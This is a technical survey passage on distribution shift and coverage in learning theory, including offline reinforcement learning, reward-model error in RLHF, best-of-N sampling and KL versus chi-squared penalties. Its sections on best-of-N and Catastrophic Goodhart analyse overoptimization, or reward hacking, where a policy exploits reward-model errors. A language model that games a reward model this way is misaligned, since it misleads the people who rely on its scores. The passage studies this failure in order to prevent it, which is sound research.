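A weaker and more familiar assumption is realizability, which here means that F contains the true value function of the best policy. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability together are not enough for efficient learning, and Foster and colleagues proved it. They construct problems with S states, two actions and only two candidate value functions, where concentrability is at most 16 and the class contains the true value function of every policy. Even so, any learner with fewer than about S^(1/3)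 samples falls short of the best return by a constant fraction of the largest possible return. Ignoring constants, this threshold is about a million samples for 10^18 states, and S can be arbitrarily large.

The proof relies on over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. Concentrability allows this because it limits only how rare the reachable states can be in the data. The unreachable states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, which a learner with far fewer samples than states cannot untangle. Foster and colleagues compare their argument to lower bounds for testing which inputs a distribution can produce. The hidden-half example involved a similar difficulty. The result holds even for problems with three time steps.

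One might object that real data come from real policies, so they can't include unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore prove another bound for data from a mixture of policies. Ignoring constants, the required sample is then at least the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)),

where C ≥ 64 is the cap on concentrability. For C = 640, γ = 0.95 and 10^30 states, this is about a million samples. But for C = 64 it is only 4, so the theorem doesn't rule out efficient learning from such data when concentrability is small.

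### How ratios multiply along a sequence

Concentrability is often large in problems with many steps. If the clinic's doctors choose a drug independently at each visit and pick drug B 10% of the time, a patient receives drug B ten times in a row with probability 10^(−10). The policy "always B" therefore has a density ratio of ten billion over ten visits.

Language models have the same problem because they write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its density ratio is the product of the token ratios. Even if training makes each token at most 1.05 times as likely, the ratio for a 500-token response can reach 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10^10.

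The second moment can be much smaller than this. Suppose that at each step, training raises the probabilities of some tokens by 5% and lowers the rest by 5%, and that each group had half of the probability before training. The second moment is then (1.05² + 0.95²)/2 = 1.0025 for one token and 1.0025^500 ≈ 3.5 for 500 tokens. The ratio reaches 4 × 10^10 only for a response made up entirely of tokens whose probabilities rose, which almost never occurs. The table gives the results for this and larger changes.

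| Change per token | Largest ratio, 500 tokens | Second moment | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^10 | 3.5 | 0.6 nats |
| 10% | 5 × 10^20 | 145 | 2.5 nats |
| 20% | 4 × 10^39 | 3.3 × 10^8 | 10.1 nats |

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio in deployment, so it adds up along the sequence while the second moment multiplies. (A nat is its unit when the logarithm is natural.)

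### The reward model's error under the new policy

In RLHF, developers usually first train a reward model r̂ to predict how much people would like a response, and then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Because r̂ was trained on an earlier model's responses, its predictions may be less accurate for the new model's responses.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this loss of accuracy. Let P be the distribution of prompts and responses used to train the reward model, Q the distribution that the new policy produces and w their density ratio. Let r be the true reward, between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient is the square root of the second moment, C = √E_P[w²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

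|E_Q[r̂ − r]| = |E_P[w·(r̂ − r)]| ≤ √E_P[w²]·√E_P[(r̂ − r)²].

The average error under the new policy is therefore at most C times the root-mean-square (RMS) error in training. If the RMS error is 0.1 and C = 5, the reward model may overstate the new policy's quality by as much as 0.5 on average, which is half the scale.

The average error can equal C times the RMS error. Suppose the reward model overstates the reward by 0.5 on one kind of response, which makes up 4% of its training data, and is exact on all others. The RMS error on that data is 0.5 × √0.04 = 0.1. If the new policy produces only this kind of response, in the same relative proportions as before, then C = √(1/0.04) = 5 and the average error is 0.5.

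The coefficient covers changes in both prompts and responses. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most the product of a coefficient for the prompts and the largest coefficient for the responses to any single prompt. If 10% of the training prompts and 50% of the deployment prompts are about programming, with no other change in the prompts, the prompt coefficient is 1.67, as in the example with night photos. With a response coefficient of 3, the overall coefficient is at most 5. Separating the two is useful because developers can reduce the prompt coefficient by collecting judgements on more programming prompts, and the response coefficient by collecting judgements on responses from a more recent policy.

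The full bound also includes the sampling error from evaluating the policy on a finite number of prompts and the error from clipping extreme log-ratios in the KL penalty. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, 99% confidence, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and clipping at 10, the sampling error is about 0.05. More evaluation prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the 0.5 from the reward model.

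### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without retraining the language model. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The method can return a response only if it is among the N draws, so the response is at most N times as likely as under the original model. This bound on the density ratio does not depend on the length of the response.

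If there are no ties in predicted reward, we can calculate the shift exactly. Let u be the fraction of the original model's responses with a lower predicted reward than a given response. Under the original model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the density ratio. The ratio's second moment is the integral of its square, N²/(2N − 1), and the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 64, these are about 32 and 3.2 nats, and the coverage coefficient is about 5.7.

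| N | Second moment | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence | Bound on reward error (RMS error 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 nats | 0.15 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 nats | 0.29 |
| 64 | 32 | 5.7 | 3.2 nats | 0.57 |
| 256 | 128 | 11.3 | 4.5 nats | vacuous |

The coefficient grows like √(N/2), and with an RMS error of 0.1 the bound is vacuous from N = 200.

Best-of-N sampling can fail when N is large. Suppose one response in a thousand has a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the reward model is exact on all other responses, whose rewards are below 1. The reward model's RMS error is only 0.03. Best-of-64 returns one of the bad responses 6% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does. Researchers call this failure overoptimization or reward hacking.

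### Does the KL penalty supply the bound?

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. This discourages large shifts, but it doesn't cap the coverage coefficient. The KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy, while C² is the average of w. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least e^(KL/2), but the KL divergence gives no upper bound on C.

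For example, suppose a policy behaves like the original model 99% of the time and otherwise gives one fixed response that the original model gives with probability 10^(−12). The KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, but C is about 10,000.

The error can be small even when the coefficient is large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy's rare response can change the average error by at most about 0.01. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), so the average absolute error rises by at most that amount. For a divergence of 0.02 nats, the increase is at most 0.1. For the 3.2 nats of best-of-64, the bound is above 1, the largest possible error, so it provides no guarantee.

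The KL divergence gives a better bound if large errors are rare enough. For normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average error under the new policy is at most σ·√(2·KL). With σ = 0.1, the bound for best-of-64 is 0.25, less than half the 0.57 from the coverage coefficient. This bound is nearly exact, because choosing the response with the largest of 64 such errors gives an average error of about 0.23.

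In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this protection disappears when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are policies with an average predicted reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from that model as close to zero as we like.

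The proof raises the probability of predicted rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c, and then lets t grow. The average predicted reward rises by at least about c for every t, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. For example, suppose a predicted reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, so the original average is 1.5, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Average predicted reward | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
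|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | about 16.5 | 0.02 nats | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 16.5 | 0.0003 nats | about 10,000 |

A light-tailed true reward can hardly change at such a small KL divergence, so nearly all of the gain is error. The coverage coefficient, by contrast, increases as the policy concentrates on rarer responses, so penalizing it would discourage this strategy.

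Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so the failure did not seem achievable with these models.

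Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure. Their theorems show only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. But they expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Their results also mean that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works today.

### Chi-squared penalties

The second moment equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so penalizing that divergence directly limits the coverage coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use such a penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to obtain a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

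The core of the argument is short. Let e be the RMS error of the reward model, and let the learner choose the policy π̂ that maximizes the average predicted reward minus βC². Let Ĉ and C\* be the coverage coefficients of π̂ and of the comparator π\*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the predicted rewards of the two policies are wrong by at most Ĉe and C\*e. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π\* on the penalized objective, its true reward falls short of the comparator's by at most

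C\*e + βC\*² + (Ĉe − βĈ²) ≤ C\*e + βC\*² + e²/(4β).

The quantity in brackets is at most e²/(4β), however large Ĉ is, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. With β = e/(2C\*), the total is 2C\*e. For e = 0.1 and C\* = 1.4, the learner loses at most 0.28 compared with π\*.

Without the penalty, the bound would be C\*e + Ĉe. Since π̂ could be any policy in the class, a useful bound requires all-policy coverage. The bound can be vacuous even when the data cover a good policy well.

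The best β depends on C\*, which we may not know. Setting β = e gives a bound of C\*e + C\*²e + e/4, which is worse but holds for every comparator at once.

No method that works from the original model and an imperfect reward model can guarantee a loss much below C\*e. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for every such method, and every C\* of at least 4 that the original model allows, some true reward makes the loss at least C\*e/4.

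### Learning from comparisons

People usually compare two responses instead of giving scores. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer response a to response b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to such comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β·ln w as the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt, because the best policy under a KL penalty has this relation between reward and density ratio. χPO, introduced by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, replaces ln w with w + ln w, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty.

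Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and R, and the class Π of candidate policies contains the best policy under the combined penalty. After excluding policies that imply impossibly large reward differences, χPO falls short of π\* by at most a constant times

R·e^(2R)·C\*·√(ln(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ after n comparisons. With R = 1, C\*² = 2, a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, an error of 0.1 takes about 800,000 comparisons, counting the constant as 2. With R = 5, an error of the same 10% of the range takes about 7 × 10^12. The exponential dependence comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If people already prefer one response 99% of the time, comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

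The guarantee also requires preferences to follow from a single reward. In another theorem, Huang, Zhan and colleagues allow preferences that go in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. The goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats. Even if the data cover such a policy with a density ratio of at most 2, and only two preference models are possible, any learner can still have an error of at least 1/8, however large the sample. Establishing that nothing beats a response also requires data on the responses that might beat it.

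### An example where the KL penalty fails

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the penalties with a single prompt. A safe response has a true reward of 1/2 and has probability 1/2 under the original model. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. All remaining responses have reward 0.

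With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then can't reliably identify the best response, because it has to guess which rare one is good, but it could still choose the safe response, for which C² is only 2.

With β = 0.05, DPO assigns the bad response a probability of about 96%. The KL penalty makes each response's new probability proportional to its old one times e^(reward/β), and the factor of e^20 outweighs the bad response's small original probability. With the same β and the same wrong guess, χPO assigns the bad response a probability of about 0.5% and chooses the safe response more than 99% of the time. In general, the density ratio of the best policy can reach about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under χPO's combined penalty.

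A larger β helps DPO. At β = 0.14, DPO chooses the safe response about 94% of the time and loses only 0.03 in average reward, though this is still ten times χPO's loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which DPO fails for every β.

Another experiment compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a language model with about a billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred to a baseline.

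| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO performs very poorly when the penalty is weak, while χPO still wins about half of its comparisons. However, the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, so comparing the two at equal β favours χPO. Their best results differ by less than a point, which is within the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but it does not show that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

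### Penalties and coverage at inference time

A chi-squared penalty can also prevent overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues show that best-of-N achieves the best possible guarantee if the comparator's density ratio is suitably bounded and N is chosen well. If only the average ratio C\*² is small, best-of-N can fall short of that guarantee. N has to be about as large as the comparator's largest ratio before the N samples reliably contain the responses we want, but the reward model's possible error grows with √N.

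An alternative to best-of-N sampling draws N responses and accepts each with a probability that depends on its predicted reward, so that the result approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Increasing N improves the approximation without weakening the penalty. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose with N and then fell, while the alternative's accuracy levelled off.

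All of these guarantees depend on the original model giving good responses a reasonable probability. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) examines whether ordinary next-token pre-training provides this. The usual measure of pre-training, cross-entropy, adds up errors over tokens, so an average excess of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens. The paper proves that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as the training data grow, without this dependence on length. But the model's coverage comes from the training corpus, so the result doesn't help with tasks that the corpus lacks.

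### Actions and the states they lead to

When a policy acts over many steps, penalizing changes in its actions may not limit the shift in the states it visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the original policy, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalizes the divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions they visit over time.

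Their theorem assumes that the predicted reward has a correlation of ρ > 0 with the true reward under the original policy. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[predicted gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. To see why, write the predicted reward as ρ times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with the true reward, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much its average can rise.

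For best-of-N, if predicted rewards are normally distributed and ρ = 0.8, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.44 standard deviations for N = 4 and 0.19 for N = 16. For N = 64 the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general. They compared the penalties in several simulations in which the predicted reward omits or distorts something important. In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

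| Method | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |

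In glucose control, applying the penalty to states and actions instead of actions alone matters far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In RLHF, a single response ends the episode, so the two ways of applying the penalty are equivalent. The difference of 0.13 between KL and chi-squared in RLHF is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter for language models too, once developers train them over multi-turn conversations or with access to tools.

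The table uses the best penalty coefficient for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could select because they knew the true reward. Their theorem suggests a coefficient of √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the predicted reward, but calculating it requires an estimate of the correlation ρ. To use occupancy penalties, they also have to estimate a density ratio, which they do with the classifier method described earlier.

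## One shift measured by every assumption

Suppose training inputs have d independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In deployment, every coordinate has mean 0.2, and the labelling rule stays the same. This shift is hardly noticeable in one coordinate, but when d = 400 most of the measures become useless.

### Reducing the shift to one dimension

Each coordinate contributes a factor exp(0.2x_i − 0.02) to the density ratio, so

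w(x) = exp(0.2·Σx_i − 0.02d).

The ratio depends on x only through the sum of its coordinates. Let u = Σx_i/√d. In training u is standard normal, and in deployment it is normal with mean Δ = 0.2√d and variance 1. In terms of u,

w = exp(Δu − Δ²/2),

which is the one-dimensional Gaussian case from the discussion of importance weighting. Its Δ is now 0.2, 2 and 4 for d = 1, 100 and 400.

As in that case, the ratio has no upper bound, and its second moment is exp(Δ²), which is now exp(0.04d). For d = 1, the ratio exceeds 100 only at inputs above 23.1, which have a training probability of about 10^(−118).

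For the total variation distance, the best event contains all inputs with q(x) > p(x), which are those with u > Δ/2. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

TV = Φ(Δ/2) − Φ(−Δ/2) = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, quote a formula for any two Gaussians with the same covariance, and it reduces to the one here.

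Adding 0.2 to every coordinate of every training point turns P into Q and moves each point a distance of 0.2√d. No transport plan can have a smaller average distance, because the average distance moved is at least the distance between the means. The Wasserstein distance is therefore also Δ.

The 0.05-weight ratio requires the event with the smallest P(E)/Q(E) among those with Q(E) ≥ 0.05. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis testing, P(E) is lowest for a given Q(E) when E collects the inputs with the highest density ratio. Here these are the inputs with u above some threshold. The same problem occurs in differential privacy, which studies how much a published result reveals about any one person in the data. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the resulting limit on tests, which in the present notation is

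P(E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q(E)) − Δ).

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that such curves are convex. This one also starts at zero, so the ratio P(E)/Q(E) is smallest at the smallest permitted value of Q(E), which is 0.05. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645,

r(0.05) = Φ(−1.645 − Δ)/0.05.

For d = 100, this is Φ(−3.645)/0.05 = 0.000134/0.05 ≈ 0.0027.

| Measure | d = 1 | d = 100 | d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
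| Largest density ratio | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Second moment | 1.04 | 55 | 8.9 million |
| Total variation distance | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.05-weight ratio, all events | 0.65 | 0.0027 | 1.7 × 10^(−7) |
| 0.05-weight ratio, at most four coordinates | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The last row covers events that depend on at most four coordinates, for which Δ is at most 0.2·√4 = 0.4.

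The Wasserstein distance grows much more slowly than the second moment, which grows exponentially because each new coordinate multiplies it by 1.04. Relative to the scale of the data, the Wasserstein distance stays constant. It is 0.2√d, which is 14% of the root-mean-square distance between two training inputs, √(2d), for every d.

This growth also occurs without normal tails. Suppose each coordinate is +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 is 50% in training and 60% in deployment. The mean again moves from 0 to 0.2. The density ratio is now bounded, but its maximum is 1.2^d, or about 83 million for d = 100. Its second moment is 1.04^d, or about 6.5 million for d = 400. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other independent coordinates with variance 1 in training and the same shift in mean can have a smaller second moment.

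### What a 1% training error guarantees

The numbers in the table have different units, so it helps to convert them into bounds on deployment error. For a classifier with a training error of 1%, the worst case is that all its errors are at the highest values of u, where deployment inputs are most concentrated relative to training inputs. Its deployment error is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + Δ) = Φ(Δ − 2.326).

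The total variation bound adds the distance to the training error. For the second moment, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R_Q ≤ R_P + √((V² − 1)·R_P·(1 − R_P)).

The weight ratio guarantees that R_Q is at most R_P/r(0.05) or 5%, whichever is larger.

The density ratio has no cap, but we can still use it by setting aside the inputs where it is large. For any B,

R_Q ≤ B·R_P + Q(w > B).

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) allows an additive term of this kind in its guarantees, so they can apply to unbounded ratios. The table uses the best B for each column. The last column assumes that the learned and true rules together use only four coordinates.

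| Bound on deployment error | d = 1 | d = 100 | d = 400 | Four coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 1.7% | 37% | 95% | 2.7% |
| Density ratio, large values set aside | 2.0% | 51% | 99% | 3.5% |
| Second moment | 3.0% | 74% | vacuous | 5.1% |
| Total variation | 9.0% | 69% | 96% | 17% |
| 0.05-weight ratio | 5% | vacuous | vacuous | 5% |

At d = 400, no method could give a useful bound from this information alone, because the worst case is 95%. At d = 100, the ranking depends on the training error. If that error falls from 1% to 0.01%, the worst case falls to 4.3% and the second-moment bound to 7.3%, but the total variation bound is still 68%.

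The Wasserstein distance is missing from this table because its bound needs a limit on how steeply the loss changes. With a ramp loss and a margin of 1, a linear classifier loses up to 20 percentage points for d = 1, and the bound is vacuous for d = 100 and 400.

### Correlated coordinates and restricted rules

Independence makes the shift much more severe. Suppose that any two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, while each still has variance 1 and a shift of 0.2. In the formula that Devroye and colleagues quote, the length of the shift is now

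Δ = 0.2·√(d/(1 + 0.5(d − 1))),

which never exceeds 0.283. At d = 400 the second moment is 1.08 instead of 8.9 million, the total variation distance is 0.11, and the 0.05-weight ratio is 0.54. The Wasserstein distance remains 4, because the means are as far apart as before.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result of this kind for causal inference, where the two distributions describe treated and untreated people. It assumes that the density ratio is bounded above and below. If the cap stays fixed as the number of covariates grows, either the covariates must be highly correlated or the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over the covariates, must shrink towards zero. With uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the means can be at most √(B − 1) apart, so a shift of 0.2 in each of 400 coordinates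 requires B to be at least 17. This minimum is far below the actual cap in the example with ±1 coordinates because it does not use the independence of those coordinates.

Restricting the rules can help as much as correlation. With a million hypotheses and 99% confidence, the realizable guarantee needs 368 examples for a deployment error of 5% when there is no shift. Dividing the allowed error by the weight ratio raises this to about 138,000 examples for d = 100 and 2.2 billion for d = 400. If the learned and true rules together use only four coordinates, about 900 examples are enough for either value of d. The million hypotheses must then include the rules for every choice of coordinates that the learner considers.

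For regression, Simchowitz and colleagues replace the density ratio with the largest ratio of deployment error to training error over the functions in a class. For linear functions, let θ be the difference between the learned and true coefficients. The mean squared error is ‖θ‖² in training and ‖θ‖² + (0.2·Σθ_i)² in deployment. The ratio of deployment error to training error is largest when all the θ_i are equal. It is then 1 + 0.04d, or 17 for d = 400.

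Even a ratio of 17 is pessimistic for a learner whose mistakes are spread evenly over all 400 directions, because the shift affects only one of them. The average ratio is (399 + 17)/400 = 1.04. The trace formula of Ge and colleagues for maximum likelihood gives the same factor, so a correct linear model needs only about 4% more data once the sample is above their threshold. Under the same shift, importance weighting makes 100,000 examples worth a hundredth of one example.

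Simchowitz and colleagues also consider predictors that add a simple function of some features to a complex function of the others. Under further assumptions, they show that ordinary least squares learns the simple part much more accurately, so a large shift in its features does less harm. Suppose the density ratio is at most 100 for all features together and 2 for those of the complex part. If the squared error in training is 0.01 overall but only 0.0001 for the simple part, their bound on the deployment error is

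2·(100 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.06,

compared with 100 × 0.01 = 1 from the factor-B argument.

### Which assumptions imply which

A cap on one measure of shift often implies a cap on another, though usually a looser one. The table lists the main implications and applies them to the photo classifier, where the share of night photos rises from 10% in training to 50% in deployment.

| Known | Implies | Implied value for the photos | Actual value |
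|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most B | V² ≤ B | 5 | 2.8 |
| Density ratio at most B | TV ≤ 1 − 1/B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Density ratio at most B | r(ε) ≥ 1/B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second moment V² | KL ≤ ln V² | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Second moment V² | TV ≤ ½·√(V² − 1) | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Second moment V² | r(ε) ≥ ε/V² | 0.018 at ε = 0.05 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence | TV ≤ √(KL/2) | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Total variation | r(ε) ≥ 1 − TV/ε | 0.2 at ε = 0.5 | 0.2 |

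The first inequality is in the paper by Ma and colleagues. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the inequalities for total variation and KL divergence, including Pinsker's. They state the cap 1 − 1/B in terms of the separation distance, which is the largest value of 1 − p(x)/q(x).

The inequalities for r(ε) have short proofs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Q(E)² ≤ V²·P(E), so P(E)/Q(E) is at least Q(E)/V². For total variation, P(E) is at least Q(E) − TV, so P(E)/Q(E) is at least 1 − TV/Q(E). The total variation bound is useful only when ε is above TV, so it gives no useful bound for the Gaussian shift with d = 1 and ε = 0.05, where the actual ratio is 0.65.

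A cap on total variation also caps the discrepancy of every hypothesis class. If no two inputs are more than D apart, total variation limits the Wasserstein distance too:

W ≤ D·TV.

W is at most D·TV, where D is the largest distance between any two points, because P can be turned into Q by leaving the mass they share in place and moving the rest, a fraction TV of the total, by at most D. For images of 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, D is 28. Gibbs and Su also give a reverse inequality, W ≥ s·TV, for finite sets whose points are at least s apart. It fails on infinite sets whose points can be arbitrarily close together.

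The converse of each implication in the table fails for some shifts. The Gaussian shift has a finite second moment but no cap B. If 1% of deployment inputs are of a new kind, the total variation distance is 0.01 but the second moment is infinite. In the earlier example with training density 2x, r(ε) is positive for every ε, but the second moment is infinite.

Some pairs of assumptions are incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. Bounds on the density ratio and on the Wasserstein distance are one such pair when the domain is unbounded. Suppose half of the training inputs are at 0 and half at M, while all deployment inputs are at M. Then B is 2, but the Wasserstein distance is M/2, which can be as large as we like. If instead all inputs move from 0 in training to 0.01 in deployment, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but there is no finite B.

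The second moment and the transfer exponent γ for small balls are also incomparable, since either can be finite when the other is infinite. Ma and colleagues point out that two Gaussians with the same mean and different variances can have a finite second moment but an infinite exponent. The same is true of the shifted Gaussians. For d = 1, the ratio of training to deployment probability for a ball of radius 1 around x falls roughly like exp(−0.2x), so no positive constant c satisfies the condition P(ball) ≥ c·t^γ·Q(ball) everywhere. For the reverse case, Pathak and colleagues consider uniform deployment inputs between 0 and 1 and a training density of (ν + 1)·x^ν. The transfer exponent is ν, but the second moment is infinite for ν ≥ 1.

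### Five effects of a loose bound

The mildest effect of a loose bound is to multiply the required sample size. A cap B on the density ratio has this effect in the realizable case and for ridge regression, and a cap V² on the second moment has it for weighted learning. The learner can still reach any accuracy, and each further improvement multiplies the data required by the same factor as it would without a shift.

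A loose bound can also slow the rate at which error falls with more data, so that this factor grows as the target error shrinks. In the Gaussian example, the weight ratio r(ε) falls as ε does. Reducing the guaranteed deployment error from 5% to 1% takes 5 times as much data without a shift, 5.6 times for d = 1, 18 times for d = 100 and 66 times for d = 400. Transfer exponents have a similar effect. In Pathak and colleagues' example with ν = 2, the squared error in estimating a function of bounded slope falls as m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−2/3).

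Additive bounds include a fixed error that no amount of training data removes. With d = 100, the total variation bound cannot guarantee a deployment error below 68%. The discrepancy, the joint error λ, the Wasserstein term L·W and the bias from estimated importance weights are added to their bounds in the same way.

In the agnostic case, a multiplicative bound amplifies the error that remains after training. If the best hypothesis has a training error of 1%, all at the highest values of u, its deployment error is 37% for d = 100 and 95% for d = 400, even with unlimited data.

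Finally, a learner that trains against every shift within a loose bound may become too cautious. For d = 400, a Wasserstein ball around P must have a radius of at least 4 to contain Q. That ball also contains a distribution in which only the first coordinate shifts, by 4 standard deviations. Suppose a rule uses only the first coordinate, and its loss changes by at most 1 per standard deviation. Its average loss can rise by at most 0.2 in deployment, but robust training has to allow for a rise of up to 4, so it may reject this rule in favour of a less accurate one. A smaller ball, or one restricted to plausible shifts, could correct this, but more data would not.

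The last table lists what each assumption provides and requires. C\* is the coverage coefficient of the comparator policy.

| Assumption | Guarantee | What the user must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap B on the density ratio | Deployment error at most B times training error | B | No finite B if any deployment inputs are missing from training; amplifies remaining error |
| Cap V² on the second moment | Weighted learning approaches the best deployment risk in the class, with n examples worth about n/V² | The density ratio at every training input | V² grows exponentially with the number of independent coordinates that shift |
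| Floor r on the ε-weight ratio | Deployment error of ε with about 1/r times the data, in the realizable case | r on regions where the learned and true rules may disagree | r is 0 if new kinds of input make up a share ε of deployment; amplifies remaining error |
| Cap on total variation | Deployment error at most training error plus the distance | The distance | Fixed error |
| Cap on discrepancy | Deployment error at most training error plus discrepancy plus λ | The discrepancy and λ | Fixed error; unlabelled data do not reveal λ |
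| Cap on Wasserstein distance | Deployment loss at most training loss plus L·W | The distance and the slope L | Fixed error, large for steep predictors; robust training can be too cautious |
| All-policy coverage in reinforcement learning | A return close to the best, if the class of value functions is also complete | A cap on the density ratio for every policy | Ratios multiply over steps; realizability cannot replace completeness |
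| Single-policy coverage in RLHF | A loss of order C\* times the reward model's error, with a chi-squared penalty | C\* and the reward model's error | An inaccurate reward model leaves a fixed error; a KL penalty alone does not cap the coverage coefficient |

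## Whether the bounds can be checked, and whether real shifts meet them

All of these guarantees assume a limit on the shift. Users have to find that limit themselves, often with only a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs as evidence. They can use such a sample to prove that a shift is large, but rarely to prove that it is small.

### What a classifier can prove about the shift

Suppose we train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. Let A be the set of inputs that it assigns to deployment. Its balanced accuracy a is

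a = ½·[Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½·[Q(A) − P(A)].

Because Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1.

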